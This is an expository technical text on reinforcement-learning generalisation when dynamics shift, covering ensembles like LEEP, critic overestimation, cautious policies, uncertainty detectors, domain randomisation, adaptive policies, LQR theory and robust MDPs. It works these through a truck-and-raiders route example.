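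An agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it takes its uncertainty into account. Suppose that, given the training pictures, a new one has a 50% chance of being a coat, 30% of being a pullover and 20% of being a shirt. An agent without memory cannot rule out answers it has already tried, but it can draw each guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities for guessing each answer are proportional to the square roots of its chances of being correct, which here gives about 42%, 32% and 26%.

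| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer "coat" every time | −10 |
| Draw each guess with the best fixed probabilities | −1.9 |
| Try coat, then pullover, then shirt | −0.7 |

The elimination strategy is also deterministic, given the guesses so far. It does well because each guess takes account of the last failure, so determinism itself was not the DQN agent's flaw.

Adding randomness to every decision does not solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues describe a maze with repeated forks, where the exit is at either the far left or the far right and every failure returns the agent to the start. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps turning that way, which succeeds half the time. With ten forks, a policy that also turns away from its chosen side 10% of the time at each later fork succeeds only 19% of the time. The extra randomness lowers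 the success rate because the agent needs to guess only at the first fork.

### LEEP, an ensemble remedy

Computing $P(M\mid D)$ exactly is impractical for large tasks. Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains several policies on different samples of the training levels. They draw each sample with replacement, so the samples overlap but differ, much as several plausible environments would. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

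$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

If two member policies both choose left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If one chooses left with probability 0.9 and the other chooses right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each half the time. Its actions are therefore more random where the members disagree. During training, each member maximises its own return minus a penalty for departing from the combined policy. Without this penalty, the members could learn incompatible strategies, and the combined policy would follow none of them properly.

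Ghosh and colleagues ran their tests on Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. They chose four games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on the full range. They compared four-member LEEP ensembles with PPO over five random seeds. LEEP achieved clearly higher test returns on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched PPO on BigFish with less variation between seeds. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, the PPO agent's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

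Part of the gain came from having several policies. On Maze, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the members' probabilities on Maze also did worse than taking the highest. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few members give only a crude approximation. The combined policy also has no memory, so it can vary its guesses but can't rule any out.

Procgen levels differ mainly in layout and appearance, so these results do not show that LEEP copes with altered friction or mass. The method also needs variation among the training episodes it resamples. If every episode has the same parameters, all the samples contain the same physics, and little in training would make the ensemble members disagree when the physics changes.

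### How a critic's predictions become inflated

A policy can also be decisive because its critic overrates an action. Many critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use their own estimate for the next state as part of the target for the current one. In DQN the target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, describe how taking the maximum inflates this target. If several actions are equally good but the estimates contain random errors, the largest estimate usually belongs to an action that the critic overrates. The same selection effect favours a policy that a simulator happens to score too highly.

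Bootstrapping then passes the error backwards. Suppose that all actions are equally good in every state and that picking the largest noisy estimate adds an average of $e$ points. If the critic's predictions are already too high by $B$, the next state contributes an error of $B+e$ to the target, discounted by γ. The predictions settle where

$$B=\gamma(B+e),\qquad\text{so}\qquad B=\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

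With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an overestimate of 1 point per step becomes an average error of 99 points. This calculation assumes that new errors arise at every step and nothing corrects them, so it shows how errors build up rather than how large they are in practice.

Neural networks can worsen the growth of overestimated action values. Raising the estimate for one action also raises the estimates for similar actions, possibly including the overrated one that caused the rise. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that the estimates can then grow without limit.

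They study offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed log of past experience. The log may not include an action that the agent overrates, in which case training can't correct the estimate. They therefore removed the maximum over actions from training, estimated the value of the policy that had produced the log, and chose the highest-valued action only when the agent was deployed. They also added a penalty that trains the agent to rank actions from successful recorded episodes above the alternatives. Together, these changes reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude.

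An agent training in a simulator can correct an overestimate by trying the overrated action and getting a poor return, which lowers the estimate. This makes runaway growth less likely, but it corrects estimates only in the states that the agent visits under the nominal dynamics. Designers usually stop training before use, and changed dynamics can then lead the agent into states where the critic's errors remain. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it is likely to pick overrated actions there. A PPO agent does not use its critic to choose actions, so after training the critic's errors mislead only people who read its predictions. Gulcehre and colleagues trained on recorded data, so extending their results to a frozen policy trained in a simulator is an inference from how the algorithms work.

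A critic's value estimates can also be far too high even when taking the maximum has not inflated them. This happens with the critic for route A once the raiders become more active. Methods that remove overestimation during training cannot remove this error.

Some designs make a policy less greedy in unfamiliar states. In *Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy*, Horprasert, Apriaskar and colleagues (2025) combine a model that imitates recorded actions with a second model that steers it towards actions with high predicted returns. The steering fades to nothing as the current state gets further from those on the best recorded run. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, they report returns 68% to 123% higher than those of competing algorithms under a distribution shift. But they warn that the imitating model's output may be unreliable if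 its data contains no examples of the unfamiliar state.

### Full speed among unfamiliar obstacles

Missing information about rewards can have a similar effect to missing information about dynamics. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) built a small driving world with a two-lane road and a ditch on each side. The car earns 1 point for every square it moves forward and loses 2 for every square of ditch. If it hits an obstacle, it loses points equal to twice its speed. The car can travel three squares per step but the driver sees only two ahead, so at top speed it can hit something that was out of sight. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they could also appear on the road.

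The policies that took no account of uncertainty almost always drove at full speed. Training had given them plenty of evidence that driving fast on the road earned high rewards, but none that obstacles there were harmful. To produce more cautious policies, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards. The networks all learned from the same situations, but their predictions could differ in new ones. The planning algorithm repeatedly drew 20 of these networks and improved the policy against the $k$ that gave it the lowest returns. Setting $k=20$ optimises the average return across all 20, while $k=1$ optimises the return under the worst one. The more robust policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some of the networks predicted a penalty for hitting obstacles on the road, as there had been for those in the ditch.

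In a simpler task, the agent earns 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly, nothing for a wrong answer, and always 0.25 for choosing "help". After training on digits, an agent relying on a single network chose help for fewer than 2% of clothing pictures. The most robust policy, with $k=1$, chose it for 89% when the algorithm planned for each picture separately, but for only 29% when one plan had to cover the whole set. For pictures of letters, the figures were 68% and 6%. All the policies labelled 96% to 99% of new digits correctly, so caution about unfamiliar pictures reduced accuracy on digits very little.

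This caution depended on training. In a version with noisy rewards and only 1% of the digits, preparing for the worst-case networks no longer led the agent to ask for help. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably gives a small reward, so it looked no safer than any other action.

Neither task involves unknown dynamics. In the driving world, the planning algorithm was given the correct rules of movement for the test and had to infer only the rewards. It also stored a separate choice for every state and evaluated every policy exactly, which is impractical for large tasks. The experiment therefore shows how missing evidence can produce reckless behaviour, but it does not show that the same method would make a robot careful on a slippery floor.

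### Disagreement among critics as a warning

Several critics can also serve as an alarm for unfamiliar dynamics. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, call their version UARL, for Uncertainty-Aware RL. They train $N$ critics to predict returns accurately on data from the nominal simulator. On data from a version with altered parameters, an extra term in the training objective pushes each critic away from its own bootstrapped target. The critics start from different random weights, so they tend to drift apart there. The warning signal is the variance of their predictions,

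$$\sigma^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i(s,a)-\mu\right)^2$$

where μ is the average prediction. The designer sets a threshold from the variance in familiar conditions and treats anything above it as unfamiliar.

In the main detection test, Danesh and colleagues varied the mass of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They widened the familiar range in stages, up to five and then ten times the original mass, and checked 100 runs at each stage. UARL consistently kept familiar and unfamiliar masses on opposite sides of the threshold, while PBRL and RORL failed to separate them. EDAC separated them well after the first widening but rarely after the second, and DARL did so only before any widening. Having a set of critics is evidently not enough, because their disagreement must still distinguish familiar from unfamiliar conditions as training continues.

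Danesh and colleagues also took policies from successive training stages, ran them in the target conditions, and found that returns rose as the critics' variance fell. This supports using variance to rank policies, but it does not show that variance is calibrated. An operator cannot tell from a variance of 5 how likely the robot is to fall. The later policies had also trained for longer, which could have both lowered the variance and raised the returns.

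Agreement can be false reassurance. If $Q^*$ is the correct value under the new conditions, the critics' average squared error is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Q_i-Q^*)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-Q^*)^2$$

and the alarm measures only $\sigma^2$. Suppose five critics have all learned that route A is worth 7.8. When the raiders become more active, nothing looks different at the depot, so all five still predict 7.8. The variance is zero, although each prediction is 19.8 points too high. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that critics may agree by coincidence on conditions they never met, or may all converge on the same biased estimate. Low variance is therefore not proof that conditions are familiar.

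They also state that any change in the parameters must change the correct values by at least a proportional amount, and conclude that the variance will reliably reveal the parameter change. Their proof does not establish this, because it relies on an inequality that, like the simulation lemma, gives only an upper bound on the change in values. Even when the correct values do change, critics trained under the old conditions may still give similar estimates.

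The check needs data recorded where the policy will be used. In the simulated tests, Danesh and colleagues collected 99 episodes under altered parameters. They also used the same kind of check to choose randomisation ranges for a real four-legged robot. They warn that incomplete or unrepresentative data can lead to overconfident policies. Because the check happens before deployment, it can't account for drift or a new attack strategy that begins afterwards unless someone collects more data and repeats the check.

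## Training on many parameter values and adapting during use

Domain randomisation replaces the single set of nominal parameters with a range, so that the agent practises on heavy and light pendulums, or against quiet and active raiders, before anyone relies on it. The designer chooses a distribution ν over the parameters ξ, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return over that distribution:

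$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

Ordinary training is the special case in which ν always gives $\xi_0$. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) states the same objective and cites an example in which a robot learned to push objects. In that example, ν covered the masses and damping coefficients of the robot's links.

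### The training loop

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe how engineers usually apply the method. The steps are roughly these:

1. Build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it against measurements.
2. Choose which parameters to vary, and over what range.
3. At the start of an episode, draw ξ from ν and set the simulator to it. The value stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent usually does not receive it.
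4. Run the policy through the episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
5. After a batch of episodes, update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO to raise the average return, then go back to step 3.

Apart from the random draw, training works as usual, so designers can add randomisation to almost any algorithm and run many simulators with different settings in parallel.

### How the range decides the result

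In the route example, route A is worth $10-110p$ per trip, where $p$ is the chance of an ambush, and route B is worth 6. If the designer draws $p$ uniformly from [0, 0.05] during training, $p$ averages 0.025 and route A averages 7.25, so training still picks route A. If the raiders later ambush 20% of trips, the truck averages −12 per trip, the same as after training at a fixed $p$ of 0.02. If the designer instead draws $p$ uniformly from [0, 0.2], $p$ averages 0.1 and route A averages −1, so training picks route B.

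The choice of route changes when the upper end of the range passes 8/110, or about 0.073. Only the average of $p$ matters here, because route A's return falls linearly as $p$ rises. Training across [0, 0.05] therefore gives the same policy as training at a fixed 0.025. Longer tasks can gain more from variation. For example, randomising friction gives a walking robot practice at recovering from stumbles.

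The policy trained on the narrow range takes route A, which is the wrong choice in the top 27% of that range, and the policy trained on the wide range takes route B, which is wrong in the bottom 18%. The table compares both routes with a truck that learns $p$ before setting out and takes the better route.

| Range of $p$ | Always route A | Always route B | Better route for each $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
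| 0 to 0.05 | 7.25 | 6 | 7.45 |
| 0 to 0.2 | −1 | 6 | 6.36 |

### The price of a wide range

Not knowing $p$ costs the truck little, because route B is a tolerable compromise. Some tasks have none. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number $x$ that a controller should bring back to zero:

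$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t,\qquad a\in\{-1.1,\ 1.1\}$$

Without control, the magnitude of $x$ grows by 10% per step in both systems. A linear controller without memory sets $u_t=kx_t$, which gives $x_{t+1}=(a+k)x_t$, so $x$ shrinks only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. This requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 when $a=1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when $a=-1.1$. No value of $k$ meets both requirements, so randomising over the two systems cannot produce a memoryless linear controller that works in both, however long the training.

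*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) includes a robot task with the same difficulty. A simulated arm must move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, but its observations don't include their weight. A policy that treats every object alike can at best aim somewhere between the two sides.

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) warn in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* that wide parameter ranges also destabilise learning and tend to produce overly conservative policies. A larger network and more data could compensate, but a car's embedded processor has little memory. They instead use a conventional controller, designed for the nominal model, to supply the basic action, while the policy learns only a bounded correction. This gives the policy less to learn, and the bound limits how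 much a bad correction can affect the machine.

### Setting the range

Designers often set the range by hand, starting from a calibrated simulator and adding a margin for whatever they could not measure. Byrd and colleagues, for instance, varied a simulated walker's contact friction from 0.05 to 4.5. Danesh and colleagues complain that designers have no clear guidance for choosing the range. It has to be wide enough to include the real conditions, but not so wide that it causes the problems just described.

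Measurements can replace some of the guesswork. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) run $N$ experiments on the real system, estimate its parameters by least squares, and compute a region that contains the true values with high probability. They draw the training parameters uniformly from that region. The region's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so running four times as many experiments halves the width.

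With little data, even a measured range may not show which route is better. Two ambushes in 100 recorded trips give a 95% confidence interval for $p$ of about 0.002 to 0.07. The midpoint, 0.036, is almost exactly the value at which the two routes are worth the same. The records also reflect only how the raiders behaved at the time of those trips.

Some methods fit the whole distribution to a fixed set of recordings. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites BayesSim, which trains a model to predict a distribution over simulator parameters from recorded runs. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, ranges fitted to real data can also compensate for effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, the fitted friction may differ from the real floor's friction because it also compensates for a flexible joint. Other methods run repeated trials on the real machine.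 *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits Chebotar and colleagues (2019) with refining the distribution after each round of real trials, which requires a machine that can safely run an unfinished policy.

A program can also widen the range of parameter values automatically as the policy succeeds. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The program moved an edge of the range outwards whenever performance there passed a threshold, and back inwards if performance dropped too low. Each new range is only slightly harder than the last. But success in the simulator doesn't show whether the range includes the real conditions.

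Danesh and colleagues use recordings from the target system to decide when to stop widening the range of simulated parameter values. They start with an unaltered simulator, slightly randomise one parameter, train the policy and its critics, and measure how much the critics disagree on the recordings. If the disagreement is above a threshold, they widen the range, collect new simulated data with the current policy, and fine-tune, treating the settings from earlier rounds as familiar. They then repeat the test. If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, they advise stopping and reconsidering either the randomised parameters or the recordings. This test can fail because the critics may agree and still be wrong.

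The agent learns nothing new from many of the values drawn from a fixed range, so another option is to search for informative ones. *Learning When to Stop* describes work by Mehta and colleagues (2020) that steers randomisation towards such values. However, this search changes ν, and with it the policy that training produces. If a designer draws half the values of $p$ from [0, 0.05] and sets the other half to 0.2 because the truck does badly there, $p$ averages 0.1125 and training produces a policy that takes route B, because the designer has in effect made active raiders common.

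### Policies that adapt during use

The two-system example becomes solvable once the controller can use the previous state. Fujinami and colleagues set

$$u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$$

and this one rule stabilises both systems. With $a=1.1$, successive values of $x$ have the same sign, so subtracting part of the previous value moves the next one towards zero. With $a=-1.1$ the signs alternate, and the next value would again have the same sign as the previous one, so the same subtraction still helps. In both systems $x$ soon shrinks by about 15% per step. The controller never calculates $a$, but the past states carry enough information about it for the correction to work.

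In larger tasks, designers use a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at every step. Training by domain randomisation rewards the network for storing whatever helps it act well under the current ξ. RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps the memory when an episode ends, so the network can use what it has stored over several episodes in the same environment. The network's weights stay fixed during use, and only the memory changes.

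Other methods estimate the parameters explicitly. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, does this in two stages. In Byrd and colleagues' version, an expert policy first trains with the true parameters, supplied by the simulator, among its inputs. A second network then learns to predict those parameters from recent states and actions. During use, its prediction replaces the true values.

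PrivilegedDreamer combines such an estimator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next and serves as the policy's simulator. At each step, a recurrent network uses the current state and the last action to update its estimate of the hidden parameter. The world model, the policy and the critic all receive an estimate. During training, the environment simulator supplies the true value ω, and the estimator is trained with a penalty of $-\ln\eta(\omega\mid x_t,a_{t-1})$, which is large when the estimator gives the true value a low probability.

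Memory alone may not be enough. Byrd and colleagues built PrivilegedDreamer on DreamerV2, a world-model system that already has a recurrent memory. But on the sorting task and another task whose goal also depended on a hidden parameter, only PrivilegedDreamer did appreciably better than random. They suggest that the ordinary training objective captures hidden parameters poorly unless the designer adds an explicit estimate. The comparison used three random seeds and stopped after 2 million steps, which they suspect was too short for RMA.

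### The delay before the estimate is right

An adaptive policy has to act before it has enough information to act well. In Byrd and colleagues' tests, the full system estimated the parameters to within 5% of their true values after a few steps. A version without the separate estimator took more than 500 steps on one task, and a simpler version settled on wrong values on two tasks. Even a few steps can be too many. SAC, which has no estimator, performed best on a task where a paddle throws a ball of unknown mass. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the throw left too little time for estimation, and that small errors then built up over the ball's predicted flight.

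The truck example shows how the delay affects the return. Suppose the truck makes 100 trips, and the raiders are either active throughout ($p=0.2$) or quiet throughout ($p=0.02$). Under a simple adaptive rule, it takes route A until the first ambush and route B from then on. If the raiders are active, the first ambush comes after five trips on average, and the truck loses 18 points on each of those trips compared with route B. If they are quiet, an early ambush may move the truck to route B unnecessarily, which loses 1.8 points per trip compared with route A. The table gives the expected shortfall from the better route over all 100 trips.

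| Rule | Quiet raiders | Active raiders | Average if active with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 0 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Always route B | 180 | 0 | 162 |
| Route A until the first ambush, then route B | 102 | 90 | 101 |

The adaptive rule has the lowest average because it risks route A on the first trip to learn whether raiders are there, then uses that information on the remaining trips. With only one trip, it is no different from always taking route A. Adaptation also depends on what the agent tries, since a truck that always takes route B never finds out whether the raiders on route A have gone.

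### What the theory guarantees about memory

Chen and colleagues analyse domain randomisation as a latent Markov decision process. As in the epistemic POMDP, the agent does not know which environment it is in, but the designer chooses the distribution over environments instead of deriving it from the training experience.

If $\xi^*$ stands for the real parameters, their measure of loss is

$$\mathrm{Shortfall}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi^*)-J(\pi,\xi^*)$$

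For the truck that takes route A against active raiders, this is 18 points per trip. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, without discounting, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, so that no shortfall can exceed $H$. Chen and colleagues prove that if the set contains $n$ equally likely environments, the best policy with memory has a shortfall of at most

$$O\left(D\sqrt{n^3H\log(nH)}\right)$$

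where $D$ limits how long the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long allows a shortfall only 10 times as large, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. Without memory, the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, and the loss per step never shrinks. If every pair of environments differs noticeably in at least one state and action, the agent can identify the right one and the shortfall grows only like a power of $\log H$.

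The proof compares domain randomisation with a simpler policy. If some policy with memory has a shortfall of at most $C$ in each of the $n$ environments, then domain randomisation, which maximises the average return, has an average shortfall of at most $C$ too. Its shortfalls therefore sum to at most $nC$, and since none is negative, no single one can exceed $nC$. Chen and colleagues then construct a comparison policy with a small $C$. The factor $n$ appears because domain randomisation only optimises the average, so the entire shortfall could fall on the real environment.

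This guarantee assumes that the real environment belongs to the set and that training finds the best possible policy with memory, which no practical algorithm is guaranteed to do. It also assumes the limit $D$, which rules out irreversible mistakes. An agent that falls into a pit while it is still identifying the environment cannot use what it has learned. Chen and colleagues prove that without this limit, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$.

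For a continuous range of parameters, the bound also requires that small changes near $\xi^*$ have small effects on the return. Its main term is then divided by the probability that ν gives a setting close to $\xi^*$. With ten independent parameters, each drawn uniformly, doubling every range cuts that probability by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and makes the bound about a thousand times weaker. A wider range is therefore more likely to include the real parameters, but it gives a weaker guarantee when it does.

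### Results for linear quadratic control

Sharper results exist for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise, and the cost at each step is quadratic in the state and the control signal. The parameters are the entries of the matrices $A$ and $B$, and the policy is another matrix, $K$, with $u_t=Kx_t$.

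In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to use data from $N$ experiments. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated parameters as exact, much like ordinary training in a calibrated simulator. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a confidence region for the parameters, and robust control protects against the worst case within that region. For all three, the proven bound on excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$ once $N$ is large. For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, the factor multiplying $1/N$ is the best any method can achieve, up to a constant.

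The factor for robust control can be much larger than the one for domain randomisation. Suppose there are ten parameters, and remaining uncertainty about one adds 1 unit to the cost while uncertainty about each of the others adds 0.01. The factor is the sum of these contributions, 1.09, for domain randomisation, and ten times the largest contribution, 10, for robust control. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that the factor for robust control must be this large, though robust control also improved more slowly in their simulations.

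Randomisation therefore has no proven advantage over trusting the estimate when data is plentiful, and the argument for it depends on having little data. They give the example of a system with $a=1.05$ and an estimate of 1.01. The controller that is optimal for the estimate uses $k=-0.0424$, so the real system's state is multiplied by 1.0076 at each step and grows without limit. Averaging over values of $a$ up to 1.1 would rule out this controller, because its cost is infinite whenever $a$ exceeds 1.0424, which makes the average infinite too. Averaging therefore protects against instability here, but it does not protect the truck in the same way, because the truck's losses are finite.

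In simulations of a three-dimensional linear system across 500 random seeds, domain randomisation stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. The proof does not explain this advantage, because its guarantee for domain randomisation requires more data than its guarantee for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues needed the extra data because they could not rule out a controller that performs well over most of a large region of parameters but very badly near the true ones. They also assume that the real system is linear, and leave open why randomisation helps when the simulator has the wrong form, though they regard this benefit as a key part of its success in robotics.

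All of this assumes that someone can find the controller with the lowest average cost. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, prove that gradient descent finds it for a finite sample of systems, provided that the systems are similar enough. Their condition limits the difference between any two systems to at most

$$\frac{1}{500{,}000\,\tau_B\,\mathrm{tr}(P)^{11/2}}$$

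where $\tau_B$ reflects the strength of the controls and $P$ the cost of controlling the system. Neither $\tau_B$ nor $\mathrm{tr}(P)$ can be below 1 in their set-up, so the systems may differ by two millionths at most. Practical randomisation varies masses and friction by far more than that. Fujinami and colleagues call the condition a technical one, needed for the analysis, and failure to meet it does not mean that training will fail.

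The 2026 extension to controllers with memory also requires the systems to be close together, and Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some sets of systems that a single controller could stabilise. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) presents an algorithm that limits each update so that the controller keeps every sampled system stable while the average cost falls. The algorithm must start from a controller that already stabilises all the sampled systems, and it reaches the best controller only under a further assumption about the shape of the cost.

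### Changes within an episode

In all these results, the parameters stay the same while the policy is in use, as they do in the training loop. Because old evidence stays valid, an agent trained this way can learn to rely on it. For clearly distinct environments, the policy that Chen and colleagues use as a benchmark takes informative actions to eliminate candidate environments until one remains, then follows the best policy for that environment until the end. If the friction changes after this, the benchmark policy does not test again.

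The same problem affects an agent that keeps updating its estimate. Suppose the truck starts with a 10% probability that the raiders are active, and updates it correctly on the assumption that their status never changes. An ambush on the first trip raises the probability to 53%, well above the 9% at which route B becomes the better choice. But 50 trips on route A without an ambush lower it to about 1 in 230,000. If the raiders then become active, it takes five ambushes in a row to raise the probability above 9% again. Since they attack only one trip in five, and every safe trip lowers the probability, the truck makes more than 30 trips on average before it changes route.

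Redrawing the parameters at every step would not fix this. Fujinami and colleagues contrast domain randomisation with work by Gravell and colleagues, where variations are independent from one step to the next and the resulting controller is robust mainly in an average sense. If yesterday's ambush chance has no bearing on today's, remembering past trips does not help. To learn how quickly to discard old evidence, an agent needs training episodes in which conditions last for a while and then change, at roughly the rate it will meet in use. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie leave systems that vary over time to future work.

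An adaptive opponent may not attack at a stable rate. Raiders who understand how the truck updates its estimate can leave it alone for 50 trips, then attack while that estimate still favors route A.

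## Training for the worst case

Raiders can defeat any estimate of attack risk based on past trips by waiting to strike until the truck regularly takes route A. A designer can instead prepare the policy for the worst conditions in a chosen range, without estimating how likely an attack is.

In the route example, let the chance $p$ of an ambush on route A lie anywhere in [0, 0.05]. Route A is worth least at $p=0.05$, where it averages 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 points per trip. Route B gives 6 points at every $p$, so worst-case training picks it, whereas averaging over the same range picked route A. If the chance is really 0.02, route B earns 1.8 fewer points per trip than route A. Worst-case training depends only on the upper end of the range and switches to route B once that end passes 0.036, while averaging switches only at 0.073.

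### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of dynamics with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics. Its solution is the policy

$$\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,P)$$

where $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of π under the dynamics $P$. The standard theory comes from two journal articles of 2005. One began as a technical report by Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*; the other is by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both address a statistical problem. People estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then optimise as though the estimates were exact, although the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in them.

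Iyengar interprets the minimum as the move of an adversary that sees the policy and then picks the dynamics that hurt it most. Researchers usually call this imaginary adversary "nature". It normally has infinitely many dynamics to choose from, so nobody can find the worst by trying them all. The robust Bellman equation makes the search manageable by taking one step at a time:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

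Here $V(s)$ is the best return the agent can guarantee from state $s$, and $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains the possible next-state probabilities after action $a$. An algorithm starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the correct values.

This adds little computation if the sets have a convenient shape. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui had already described an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the non-robust calculation.

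### Why rectangularity helps and hurts

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst-case dynamics for each state and action can be chosen independently. The minimisation over all dynamics therefore splits into a smaller one for each state-action pair.

A rectangular set can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a drone has to fly to a village and back on a battery that lasts 35 minutes. Each leg takes 10 minutes with a tailwind and 20 with a headwind. In a steady wind the round trip takes 30 minutes, because a headwind on the way out becomes a tailwind on the way back. A rectangular set allows a headwind both ways, which takes 40 minutes, so the robust policy keeps the drone on the ground. This is sensible if the wind may turn during the flight, but needlessly pessimistic if it can't. Similarly, for a robot walking on a uniform floor, a rectangular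 set can allow the floor to be slippery under one foot and sticky under the other.

Linking the choices removes this pessimism but usually makes the problem intractable. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report that without rectangularity even computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the best policy among those without memory or randomness is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set involves only two possible dynamics.

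Rectangularity also allows the dynamics to change each time the agent repeats an action in the same state. Iyengar proves that this doesn't make the worst case any worse for a policy that uses only the current state, because some fixed dynamics in the set are already as bad for it as any changing ones. Such a policy's guarantee therefore also covers drift and adaptive opponents, as long as the resulting dynamics stay inside the rectangular set. But if the dynamics are unknown and fixed, the best policy generally uses memory to learn about them, which a memoryless policy cannot do.

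### An opponent that can ambush either route

So far the raiders have threatened only route A. Suppose they can now wait on either route, but not both, and the reward for route B is 6 if it is clear and −100 if they are there.

| | Raiders on route A | Raiders on route B |
|---|---|---|
| Truck takes route A | −100 | 10 |
| Truck takes route B | 6 | −100 |

Raiders who know the truck's habits can hold any fixed choice to −100. If the truck instead takes route A with probability $x$, it averages $6-106x$ when the raiders wait on A and $110x-100$ when they wait on B. The two are equal at

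$$x=\frac{106}{216}\approx0.49$$

where the truck averages about −46 wherever the raiders wait. Any other $x$ gives them a better place to wait. Being unpredictable is therefore worth 54 points per trip against this opponent. It costs about 2 points per trip if there are no raiders at all, because the mixture then averages 8 while route A would pay 10.

Averaging over possible opponents produces a single route instead of this mixture. If the designer places the raiders on each route half the time during training, route A averages −45 and route B −47, so training picks route A every time. Raiders who notice can wait there and leave the truck with −100.

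A rectangular set with separate choices for every action also fails here. It lets nature place the raiders on whichever route the truck takes, so both routes have a worst case of −100 and randomising gains nothing. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps states separate but allows links between the actions in one state, such as the raiders being unable to block both routes at once. Suilen and colleagues note that the best policy may then have to be random, and that its value depends on whether nature sees each action before responding. In their example, the agent can guarantee 75 if nature does not see the action, but only 55 if it does. A scout at the depot would likewise remove the truck's gain from randomising, since the raiders could move after learning which way it went.

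### Measuring the distance from the nominal dynamics

To decide which dynamics belong in the set, a designer needs a measure of how far they differ from the nominal ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\ln\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}$$

where $\hat P$ holds the nominal probabilities. It is zero if $P$ and $\hat P$ agree, and large if $P$ often produces outcomes that are rare under $\hat P$. The uncertainty set contains every $P$ whose divergence is at most a budget ε.

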